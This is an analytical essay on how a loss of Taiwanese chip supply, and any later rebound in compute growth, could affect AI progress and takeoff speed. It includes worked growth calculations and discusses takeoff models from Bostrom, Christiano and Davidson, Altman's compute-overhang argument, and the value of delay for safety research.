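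Optical fibre was the closest match in shape, as its performance stalled and then climbed rapidly back to its trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because the fourth generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

Only the land speed record showed faster growth after an outside interruption, and that growth soon stopped again. It is a weak case because few people spent much money on record-breaking cars. If the record had mattered economically or strategically, somebody might have built a jet car earlier, and progress might have been smoother.

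Heninger also looked at bans that governments later lifted. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began in 1920, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though he could not find good data on costs. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation could make new reactors ten times cheaper, but extending the 1960s cost trend to the present would make them about a million times cheaper.

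A reader of the study proposed interwar navies as another example. A treaty had limited battleship construction, and countries built warships rapidly after it lapsed in 1936. Heninger checked naval tonnage figures and found an apparent overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He didn't trust the figures, which mixed warships with supply ships and seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places. Tonnage also depends mostly on how much a country wants to spend on its navy, so a world war explains the American boom better than stored-up technical progress does. The case still shows that an industry can grow very fast when a government is determined to pay for it.

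Heninger knew of no good example of an overhang, and he expected AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. That is a fair reading of his examples, but they can't show how rare catch-up is, because the study doesn't count how many technologies suffered an outside interruption.

One reader objected on the AI Impacts site that most technologies need research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This argument doesn't apply to an outage, which cuts off the supply of compute. The objection is still partly right, because a developer can buy chips much faster than it can repeat years of research, but all developers together can't buy more chips than the factories make.

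### What could push growth above its old rate

Buyers would probably want far more chips than usual when the fabs reopened, because AI companies want a stock of chips and would be short of the stock they had planned. In October 2026, with the fabs running normally, C.C. Wei of TSMC said that the gap between demand and supply was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, since customers kept raising their orders, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

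Some of those buyers would have money and sites ready. Wei told investors in January 2026 that he had asked about power, turbines, server racks and cooling, and found no serious problems. According to Stratechery, one customer had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier. The money is less certain than the sites, because cloud companies could keep what they had not spent only if their other businesses stayed profitable.

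New factories might also be nearly ready. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026 and planned to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six abroad. After an outage that left its existing fabs intact, TSMC could finish those plants and have more capacity than before. But about 70 per cent of them would be in Taiwan, where a blockade would also stop the delivery of tools.

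Governments would have strong reasons to help pay. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (Mickle, 2026) published figures from a confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 per cent, or 2.5 trillion dollars, and Chinese output by 16 per cent. The American loss would be nearly fifty times the subsidies in the Chips Act. The American government has already intervened directly by taking a 10 per cent stake in Intel in 2025, in return for 8.9 billion dollars it had promised the company.

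An outage could also create the competition that TSMC has lacked. Stratechery argues that TSMC would invest much more if it feared losing customers to a rival, and that the rival would add its own investment. Customers normally have little reason to risk moving to Samsung or Intel, but a long outage would force them to move. When TSMC returned, it would probably compete hard to win them back. Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others.

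### What could hold growth back

An 11 per cent fall in American output would be twice the fall in the 2008 recession. The figure is only a rough guide, because the industry study it comes from predates the AI boom and its method isn't public. The figure also includes the effects of losing chips for cars, phones and other products as well as AI. The study found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months, so a short blockade might do much less damage. In a longer one, companies would lose revenue they needed to buy chips later.

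A collapse in the value of AI companies could do more harm than the recession itself. Investors were already worried about a bubble in October 2026. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warned that chipmakers would quickly be hurt if their biggest customers slowed their spending. In an outage, companies that owned chips could charge more for their use, while those that depended on new chips might fail. If the outage also set off a banking crisis, past recoveries would make full catch-up to trend look unlikely.

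Foundries might hesitate to build new factories even if demand held up, because they have to pay for them whether or not anybody uses them. Stratechery shows that TSMC reacted slowly to the AI boom. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not start to climb until 2025, when it rose by 37 per cent to 41 billion dollars. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about the next increase and that careless investment would be a "big disaster".

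TSMC has since become bolder, with a 2026 budget of 60 to 64 billion dollars, about 50 per cent more than in 2025. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company left that budget unchanged even as it raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44 per cent. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that Wei also said the company was planning prudently for 2027, though he was worried about weak consumer markets rather than AI. So TSMC does invest heavily when demand looks durable, but it took more than two years to be convinced.

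After an outage, it would be even harder to know which orders would last. Many would come from customers replacing the chips they had missed, and those orders would end once they had caught up. A fab built to meet that peak in demand might open after it had passed. Government-funded rival fabs begun during the emergency might open around the same time, adding to the risk of a glut. A cautious foundry would therefore run its existing fabs at full capacity and make customers wait, and the result would be closer to resumption than to catch-up.

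The risk of another blockade would remain too. Insurers and lenders would probably charge more for anything in or near Taiwan, and customers would want more of their chips from elsewhere. American-made chips cost over 25 per cent more, according to Mickle. If that raised the price of computing power by a quarter and budgets stayed the same, buyers would lose only about three months of growth at the old rate. The real effect on price would be smaller, because making the chip is a small part of the cost of a complete system. Political risk would do more damage if it made TSMC reluctant to build in Taiwan before it had enough engineers abroad. Losing engineers who scattered during the crisis would be a particular problem, because new plants need the same experienced people as the old ones.

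After a halt of a few months that left the fabs intact, most of the lost ground could plausibly come back within a few years, since the companies, their plans and most of their money would survive. After two years without supply, growth seems more likely to resume with partial catch-up, because TSMC would have missed two years of expansion in Taiwan. Destruction of the fabs would probably slow growth for several years. If growth then returned to its old rate, the lag behind the old trend would be much longer than the original halt.

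### Telling catch-up from resumption

Analysts would need to compare the results with a forecast made before the outage to tell a catch-up from a permanent loss. Economists have often made the mistake of recalculating the trend after a downturn. Cerra and Saxena point out that the gap between actual and potential output in the United States closed after the financial crisis because forecasters lowered their estimates of potential output, not because the economy caught up. If analysts drew a new trend line through the outage years, a permanent loss of AI chips could also look like a recovery.

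Even a forecast made in advance would have a wide margin of error. Over a two-year outage and two years of recovery, the compute stock's two recent growth rates, 3 and 2.6 times a year, give trend levels that differ by a factor of about 1.8. That gap equals about seven months of growth at the lower rate, so a shorter lag might reflect only the choice of trend.

Strong deliveries in the first year wouldn't be much evidence of full catch-up either. They could come from wafers that had been stored until they could be packaged, and the factories might not be able to repeat them. To catch up fully, the stock of chips would have to grow faster than its old rate until it reached its earlier trend.

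Rental prices would help explain why the stock of chips was growing slowly. If the stock grew no faster than before while rents stayed high, factory capacity would be limiting growth, and catch-up might still come once new factories opened. If rents fell instead, buyers would have lost interest or run out of money, and growth would more likely stay low.

The earliest sign of whether chip supply would catch up to its old trend would be foundry spending, since factories take years to build. Before any outage, analysts' average forecast for TSMC's investment in 2027 was 75 billion dollars, while Goldman Sachs forecast 85 billion and UBS 90 billion, according to 张. If TSMC and its rivals together spent far more after reopening than had been forecast for those years, they would be building enough capacity to catch up. If they only resumed their old plans two years late, the expected factories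 would also open two years late.

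## How large and how sudden the jump could be

In the opening example, chips and algorithms each doubled every year. The possible jump is much larger at rates closer to recent ones. Suppose physical compute normally grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and algorithmic efficiency triples, so that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The numbers below illustrate what a two-year halt would do at those rates and are not a forecast.

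### The jump at fourfold growth

| | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the halt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two years later, without a halt | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Two years later, with the halt | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Three years later, without a halt | 64 | 27 | 1,728 |

The halt leaves effective compute 16 times below its trend. All of that gap is in chips, because this version assumes that algorithms keep improving at the usual rate. The size of the jump in the first year back depends on which of the four outcomes follows, and three of them are easy to work out:

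- With resumption, physical compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. It reaches 108 and stays 16 times below trend.
- Closing half the gap on a logarithmic scale shrinks it from 16-fold to 4-fold. Physical compute has to grow by its usual factor of 4 and by another 4 to make up ground, so effective compute grows 16 × 3 = 48-fold.
- With full catch-up, physical compute grows 4 × 16 = 64-fold, and effective compute grows 64 × 3 = 192-fold.

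If research slows because the compute available for experiments is frozen, efficiency might rise only about 3.2-fold during the halt instead of ninefold. Effective compute would then be 3.2 times its pre-halt level when the chips return, and reaching the trend level of 1,728 times within a year would require about 540-fold growth (1,728 / 3.2).

The 540-fold jump ends at the same level as the 192-fold one and is larger only because AI made less progress during the halt. It is also unrealistic, since algorithms would have to improve 8.4-fold in a year. In the ideas equation, fourfold compute growth goes with threefold efficiency growth when β is 1 and λ is 0.79. With those values, a steady 64-fold rise in experiment compute over the year would improve algorithms only 3.7-fold, and effective compute would grow about 240-fold.

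### What the old factories could deliver

None of these figures says where the chips would come from. If a stock grows fourfold a year, new chips arrive at a yearly rate of ln 4, or 1.386, times the stock at that moment. Suppose the factories return to the rate they had reached just before the halt and hold it for a year. Suppose also that engineers kept improving chip designs 1.6-fold a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues found for the chips in leading supercomputers. Each new chip is then 1.6² = 2.56 times as fast as the old ones, and

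*stock after one year = 1 + 1.386 × 2.56 = 4.55*

The stock grows about 4.5-fold, which is slightly more than the usual fourfold but far less than the 64-fold growth required for full catch-up. If algorithms continue to improve on trend, effective compute grows about 14-fold instead of 12-fold.

Even that estimate is too high, because two years of stored designs are more likely to give a 1.6-fold gain than a 2.56-fold one. The stock would then grow 3.2-fold, or only 2.4-fold if the first year's chips all used designs from before the halt. Slower algorithmic progress would reduce the jump further, because a laboratory whose experiment compute has only just started growing again can't triple its algorithmic efficiency in a year. In the ideas equation, restored output then raises effective compute fivefold to eightfold in the first year. This is less than in an ordinary year, so there would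 be no rebound.

These calculations also start the year on the day output returns to its old rate. In the gradual restart described earlier, the fabs would take about a year to reach that rate and would ship about two and a half months' worth of full output in their first twelve months. If those chips used old designs, they would enlarge the stock by about 30 per cent.

A large jump therefore requires more capacity than existed before the halt. With chips 2.56 times as fast, closing half the gap in a year would take 4.2 times the old output, and closing all of it would take about 18 times.

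Wafers would be the easiest input to increase. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but over 90 per cent of advanced packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If they had outbid every phone and computer maker, they could have had about eight times as many wafers but packaged only about a tenth more chips. The spare share of wafers is shrinking, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips move to newer processes.

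Packaging capacity can grow quickly. Estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. Closing half the gap would take an expansion almost as large during the halt, when much of TSMC's packaging would be behind a blockade. Memory might be less of a problem. Manufacturers in South Korea could stockpile it or add production lines if somebody paid them to make memory that no factory could yet use. Such funding is plausible, since customers reportedly offered in 2026 to pay for new lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers.

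Doubling capacity by the time the fabs reopened seems more achievable, especially if builders could finish plants already under construction. The stock would then grow about eightfold in the first year of full output, and effective compute about 24-fold. That rebound would be twice the usual growth, but only an eighth of the jump that full catch-up implies.

### Other growth rates and lengths of halt

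Fourfold growth a year is high for the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects 2.25-fold a year. The table shows the same calculation for these rates and for other lengths of halt. In every case, algorithms stay on their trend of threefold improvement a year and chip designs improve 1.6-fold a year.

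| Normal growth of physical compute | Length of halt | Effective compute, resumption | Effective compute, half the gap closed | Effective compute, full catch-up | Physical growth that full catch-up needs | Physical growth from restored output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 times | 6 months | 12 times | 17 times | 24 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.0 times | 1 year | 12 times | 24 times | 48 times | 16 times | 3.2 times |
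| 4.0 times | 2 years | 12 times | 48 times | 192 times | 64 times | 4.5 times |
| 4.0 times | 3 years | 12 times | 96 times | 768 times | 256 times | 6.7 times |
| 3.3 times | 2 years | 9.9 times | 33 times | 108 times | 36 times | 4.1 times |
| 2.6 times | 2 years | 7.8 times | 20 times | 53 times | 18 times | 3.4 times |
| 2.25 times | 2 years | 6.8 times | 15 times | 34 times | 11 times | 3.1 times |

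The full catch-up figure is very sensitive to the growth rate. Using 2.6 instead of 4 cuts it from 192 to 53. Both figures assume that full catch-up is possible, which is open to debate.

Restored output compares better with normal growth when normal growth is slower, because the industry has missed less factory expansion. If the stock normally grows 2.6-fold a year, it would grow 3.4-fold in the first year after the old factories restart, about a third more than usual. This extra growth depends entirely on the assumption about chip design. If two years of stored designs improve chips 1.6-fold in total, the stock grows 2.5-fold, slightly less than normal. AI 2027 assumes that chips improve only 1.35-fold a year and that the stock normally grows 2.25-fold. Under those assumptions, restored output gives 2.5-fold growth.

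A short halt produces no rebound from the old factories. At fourfold growth, the halt has to last about 20 months before better designs make up for the factories' lost expansion. The table shows a larger rebound after longer halts, but only on the assumption that engineers keep improving designs at full speed for years without testing any of them in silicon.

### From new chips to trained models

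Turning finished chips into better AI would take more time. The table shows the steps from shipment to a new model, assuming a suitable data centre is ready. The ranges for testing and post-training are guesses.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Delivery and installation | 6 weeks to 6 months |
| Finding faulty chips, cables and software in the new cluster | 1 to 3 months |
| The main training run | 3 to 6 months |
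| Post-training and testing the model | 1 to 3 months |

The range for installation comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which treats about three months as typical. Together the steps take six to eighteen months, although some can overlap. Debugging could take longer than usual after an outage, since the first new chip generation would be unfamiliar to the people installing it.

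If no site were ready, the delay would be much longer. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips normally takes one to two years from planning to use, and that a very large one, or its power plant, takes two to three. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, so a determined company can go much faster. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation for the large sites Epoch AI follows.

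Companies could do this work during the halt, but they would need a reason to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a large site at 44 billion dollars per gigawatt of server power, of which 14 billion goes on everything except the computing hardware. A company with ten gigawatts of empty sites would therefore have 140 billion dollars tied up and earning nothing. That scale is realistic, since OpenAI internally forecast a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Plans for sites change even when chips are plentiful. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, Texas, and that Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres.

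Large sites also open in phases. Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start operating in March 2026 but not be complete until September 2027. Chips from a recovering factory would arrive gradually anyway, so a developer would have to choose between training on part of a cluster and waiting for the rest.

A developer that suddenly had 64 times as much compute would also have reason to go slowly because it would have no recent training run near that size to learn from. Epoch AI points out that it helps to know how well an algorithm scales before starting a much larger run or building much more hardware for it. A cautious developer might scale up in two eightfold steps, which would add at least one training run of several months. Skipping the intermediate step is possible but reckless, since the developer would risk wasting its largest run on a method that failed at the new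 scale.

Investors have a similar reason to proceed in stages. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model. By that estimate, a 64-fold increase would add nearly two years. Epoch AI says the true effect could be much smaller. Companies could also get through part of the wait during the halt.

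Some gains would come sooner, because a laboratory could use new chips as soon as they were running to do more experiments and run more copies of its existing AI systems, months before it finished training a better one. If AI systems were already doing much of the research, the extra experiments and copies could matter more than the next large training run.

### Sending the chips to one developer

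One developer's share of the world's AI compute could jump even if the total stock grew at an ordinary rate. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 10 per cent of the stock when the factories reopen, and restored output adds 3.55 times the old stock in a year, as in the calculation with chips 2.56 times as fast.

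| Share of new chips that the developer gets | Growth of its physical compute in one year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 times |
| 30% | 12 times |
| 100% | 36 times |

Even without new factories, the compute of a developer that received everything would grow by more than the halfway point, on a log scale, between normal growth and the 64-fold growth of full catch-up. With algorithms on trend, its effective compute would grow about 110-fold. If researchers had found a scale-dependent method as important as the Transformer during the halt, that method would multiply effective compute by roughly another 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, taking the total to nearly 400-fold.

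No single developer would get all the new chips in a normal market, because cloud companies would keep some for their own uses and their customers would hold contracts. It might happen if a government intervened in an emergency or most rivals went bankrupt during the halt. But giving one developer every new chip would produce almost as large a jump without an outage. In an ordinary year, when the total stock grows fourfold, a developer that started with a tenth of the stock and received every new chip would increase its own stock 31-fold. The danger comes from concentrating the chips in one company, and an outage adds to it mainly by giving governments a reason to intervene and leaving fewer competitors.

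If the computing power of the largest single data centre kept doubling every seven months, the rate that Epoch AI measured, it would grow about 11-fold in two more years. If builders had prepared the power and cooling for a site of that size, and the first new chips went there instead of to many smaller sites, the largest possible training run could grow much faster than the world's total computing power.

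### A simulation of an invasion

The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates how the loss of Taiwan might affect the race to superintelligent AI. It takes its figures from the scenario AI 2027, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. In the simulation, an invasion destroys Taiwan's chip industry in March or November 2026, and the flow of new chips to American companies falls 12- to 18-fold. The American government may then give OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which immediately multiplies OpenBrain's stock by 2.5. At its usual growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, OpenBrain would take about nine months to grow that much.

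In the post's projections, if research progress is proportional to compute, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in total operations 41 months after May 2025 following a November invasion, even with the pooled chips. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of compute, OpenBrain stays ahead, but its lead shrinks to eight months if DeepCent also steals one of its models, or to three months if the invasion comes in March.

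These results deserve little weight. The starting figures come from a scenario, and in the code DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold per year after the invasion, although according to the post both countries would have to rely on domestic chips. That assumption accounts for much of the narrowing of the gap. The simulation also can't test the rebound argument, because Taiwanese supply never returns. OpenBrain's deliveries drop once and then grow from the lower level at their old rate, so growth recovers by assumption but deliveries never catch up to their earlier trend.

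## What a rebound would do to takeoff speed

A rebound is a year of unusually fast growth in AI capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A rebound can shorten takeoff only if the two overlap, though the rebound argument treats faster capability growth as faster takeoff. For example, if effective compute grew 48-fold in 2029 instead of the usual 12-fold, but AI did not reach human-level research ability until 2034, the rebound would be over years before takeoff began.

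Speed is also different from continuity, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA points out. Progress is continuous if capabilities improve smoothly and predictably, even if they improve very fast. The blog essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

### What Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson expect

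Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. He calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*. His model of it is a simple ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In this model, a hardware overhang speeds up takeoff by lowering recalcitrance.

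A chip rebound is far too slow to cause what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff. In his scenario the machines are already running when the AI arrives, whereas after an outage somebody still has to make, ship and install the chips. That takes months, so a rebound could at most shorten a moderate takeoff. One reader in the same discussion describes hardware overhangs as one-off events, and so is a rebound, since growth returns to its usual rate once the stock of chips has caught up.

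In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that takeoff will probably be continuous. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the AI itself, so somebody should build it first, and it would already transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a more abrupt change, replies in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress can look smooth in hindsight, to people who know which measure to plot, without having looked smooth at the time.

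An outage could weaken Christiano's argument in one respect. If a developer went straight from its old cluster to one 64 times larger, it would skip the slightly worse models in between. Developers have good reasons to scale up in smaller steps, but one that feared losing a race might make the jump anyway.

The model in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is the easiest to apply to an outage, because it measures how far AI has to advance in effective compute. Takeoff in this model starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could automate all of them, which is roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson's best guess is that the largest training run needs 10,000 times as much effective compute at the end as at the start, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times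 plausible. The evidence for this multiple is thin. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about 100,000 times, while comparisons of brain size and ability in people suggest about 100 times.

The time is the distance divided by the speed of growth. Davidson gets about eight years if only human investment drives progress, and about five once AI helps with research and raises economic output. When he varies all the inputs over their plausible ranges, the median is three years, and 80 per cent of the results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He expects the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

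### From a growth factor to a number of years

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and the higher of two capability levels needs *D* times as much of it as the lower one, then

*years between the levels = log D / log g*

Crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold distance takes 3.7 years at 12-fold yearly growth. The table is a new calculation that applies the growth factors worked out earlier for a two-year halt. It assumes that chip supply normally grows fourfold a year and that algorithmic progress stays on trend. From the second year after the halt, growth is again 12-fold a year.

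| After chips return | Growth in the first year back | Passage that begins when chips return | Passage that begins when the halt begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, for comparison | 12 times | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Resumption | 12 times | 3.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Half the gap closed | 48 times | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Full catch-up | 192 times | 2.6 years | 3.7 years |

If takeoff begins when the halt does, it can't end sooner than it would have without a halt, because full catch-up only brings effective compute back to the level it would have reached anyway. But progress would be less even, with AI covering about three-quarters of the distance (on a log scale) in the last 1.7 years instead of a little under half.

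A passage that begins as the chips return can be up to 1.1 years shorter than normal, but only if the stock of chips grows 64-fold in a year, which is more than any plausible set of factories could supply. If TSMC doubled its capacity during the halt, effective compute would grow about 24-fold and the passage would be about three months shorter. If the old factories resumed their old output with much better chip designs, the passage would be less than three weeks shorter. With more realistic designs and slower research, effective compute would grow only five- to eightfold in the first year, and the passage would take two to four months longer than normal.

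These results depend heavily on the distance between the two levels. If they are 100-fold apart, AI would normally take 1.9 years to get from one to the other, and full catch-up would cut that to between ten and eleven months. If they are 100 million-fold apart, full catch-up would cut the time from 7.4 years to 6.3.

A rebound also saves less time when software is already improving very fast. Suppose human-level AI increases research effort tenfold and ideas do not get harder to find. Davidson's rate of one doubling in algorithmic efficiency a year would then become ten doublings a year, or about a 1,000-fold improvement. With ordinary fourfold annual growth in chips, a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute would take 13 months. With 64-fold growth, it would take 10 months. The extra chips might also speed up the research itself, so the saving could be larger.

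In Davidson's model, growth could also be slower after an outage, because developers would have less room to enlarge their biggest training runs quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and that the remaining room for growth would fall to 10- to 100-fold by 2030. Developers would use up some of that room during an outage, when taking chips from other uses would be almost the only way to keep scaling. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* repeats the objection that developers would leave no useful hardware idle, and this objection would be hard to dispute after two years of shortage.

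### Altman's claim about short timelines

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the idea of an overhang to argue for building advanced AI sooner. In February 2023 he wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. He thought that if AI generally smarter than humans arrived early, takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang".

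One participant there explained that if everybody stopped work on such AI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that the AI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. If it were built sooner, it would need a large, expensive machine, so there would be fewer copies of it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly calls it plausible that the overhang is lower now than it will be later. It also warns that new computing technology or a sudden flow of capital could abruptly increase the supply of compute. The end of a chip outage could also cause an abrupt increase.

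Another participant thought Altman had it backwards, because if advanced AI arrives soon, developers will still have plenty of room to scale up their spending on compute. The disagreement is partly about the word "overhang". Altman's defender used it to mean how much computing power a given sum would buy, while the critic meant how much more money developers could spend.

Altman then set out to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of compute. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that this contradicted his case for short timelines. Its author later commented that the post had held up well, since OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. One LessWrong reader suspected that Altman's argument had merely rationalised what he already wanted to do.

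Altman's defenders replied that new chips are not an overhang if developers use them straight away. They argued that progress stays gradual because developers see what each increase in compute does before the next one arrives, and that the danger comes from a large stock of chips, idle or used for other things, that AI could suddenly take over. A critic answered that new factories would make chips cheaper for everybody and keep producing whatever sold best, including chips that suit many kinds of AI.

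The defenders' point about gradual progress is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem with Altman's original claim. If low overhang is the reason to build advanced AI soon, building more chip factories weakens that reason.

Another reply held that the critics had misunderstood the terms, because a slow takeoff starts earlier than a fast one. That is often true, but it does not mean that every delay makes takeoff faster. In a thought experiment from the same debate, everybody on Earth falls asleep for 20 years and then carries on where they left off. AI arrives 20 years late, but takeoff is as fast as it would have been without the delay.

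Altman's claim does not apply to a loss of Taiwanese chips, because it depends on hardware improving and accumulating while AI development is delayed. In an outage, the factories would stop while AI research continued. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a simple model in which investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency can each have an overhang. In this model, if timelines are short, increasing investment or pausing software progress can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because developers can run more AI researchers when takeoff starts. An outage would limit what investment could buy while software kept improving, so by the same reasoning it should lower that maximum for as long as chips stayed scarce.

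### Before, during or after takeoff

If supply returns several years before AI reaches human-level research ability, takeoff should be unchanged or somewhat slower. With full catch-up to the old trend, AI reaches that ability at the same time and with the same number of chips as it would have without the disruption. With resumption at the old growth rate, it gets there later, and possibly with fewer chips. If the number of chips normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms stay on trend throughout, a two-year halt delays any given level of effective compute by about 1.1 years. AI then reaches that level of compute with better algorithms and 3.4 times fewer chips than it otherwise would have.

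The smaller stock of compute would slow takeoff if the better algorithms saved compute only in training, because a laboratory could then run 3.4 times fewer AI researchers. If the same algorithms also cut the compute needed to run finished models by a factor of 3.4, the number of AI researchers would be about the same. If the halt also delayed algorithmic progress by two years, as the ideas equation implies in the long run, takeoff would start two years late but proceed at the usual speed.

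Takeoff could become faster if the new chips arrive while it is under way, but the timing would have to be quite precise. After a long halt that left the fabs intact but ruined the unfinished wafers, a gradual restart would increase the world's stock of chips by only about 30 per cent in the first twelve months. Davidson expects takeoff to last less than a year. If it began the day the blockade ended, most of the new chips would therefore arrive too late to affect it.

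The risk is greater if one developer gets the new chips. A developer with a tenth of the world's stock would quadruple its compute by taking all of that 30 per cent. The risk would also be greater if takeoff began about a year after the blockade ended, when the old fabs were back at full output and new ones might be opening.

If takeoff is over before the chips return, they can't change its speed, but they can still change how many advanced AI systems there are. AI Impacts points out that if the software for powerful AI comes before cheap hardware, the first such AI should be expensive to run and therefore rare. New chips would end that scarcity, and the number of copies could grow as fast as factories could make chips. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI with no additional machinery would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise economic output only about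 sixfold. Even very capable AI might therefore design new chips much faster than anybody could build fabs to make them.

Nobody can say with confidence which of these timings would apply to a halt that began in January 2027. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune (2026), its AI agents now do over three times as much research as its human staff in the same time. But people still direct that research, and the agents could do a lot of routine work while overall progress remained modest. If OpenAI met its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, takeoff might begin during a two-year halt and end before the factories recovered. With the settings described earlier, the AI Futures Model's estimate for fully automated coding is 2030 even without a halt, and a halt would delay it. In that case, supply would return before takeoff. The rebound would make takeoff faster only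 if the two-year halt ended at just the right time.

### When scarce chips slow takeoff

If takeoff began near the end of a two-year halt, far fewer chips would be available than without the halt. If the stock had been growing fourfold a year, it would be at one-sixteenth of its trend level. In Davidson's model, a shortage of compute for experiments can hold back software progress.

How much the shortage slowed takeoff would depend mainly on the strength of the software feedback loop, since a strong loop could run on existing chips. Even if takeoff sped up when supply returned, it might take longer overall than if chips had been plentiful from the start. People who worry about the rebound usually compare progress after the shortage with progress during it instead.

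Destroyed fabs would slow takeoff for longer. If the world's compute grew only 1.5-fold a year while companies rebuilt, instead of fourfold, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 10,000-fold passage would take about 6 years instead of 3.7. It would take nearly 13 years if algorithmic progress settled at the rate the ideas equation gives for such slow growth in compute. Reaching that rate would take years, so the realistic figure is between the two.

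These times leave out any help from AI in research. In Davidson's model, automation makes the passage about 2.5 times as fast. Dividing by 2.5 gives roughly 1.5 years with the usual growth in chips and 2.4 to 5 years with slow growth. The slow-growth estimate is probably too short, because AI researchers need chips too.

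## What the delay is worth for safety

A loss of Taiwanese chips would give safety researchers extra time, but a rebound could offset some of it by speeding up progress later, when they might need the time more. Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, asks how much better it is to have two years' worth of AI progress over two years than to have none for two years and then an instant jump to the same point.

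AI reaches the same level by the same date whether progress is smooth or stalls and then jumps, but after a jump nobody has had time to work with the intermediate models. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable shortly before dangerous models arrive, when researchers have stronger models and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Smoother progress also gives governments and auditors more time to prepare.

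A chip outage would match the second case only roughly, because even in the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, progress would slow a lot but not stop. The later jump might also be small or never come, in which case dangerous AI would arrive later than without the outage.

### Months gained and months lost

The value of the delay is the safety work that people do in the extra time, less the work they lose because later stages pass faster:

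*net value = extra early months × worth of an early month − late months lost × worth of a late month*

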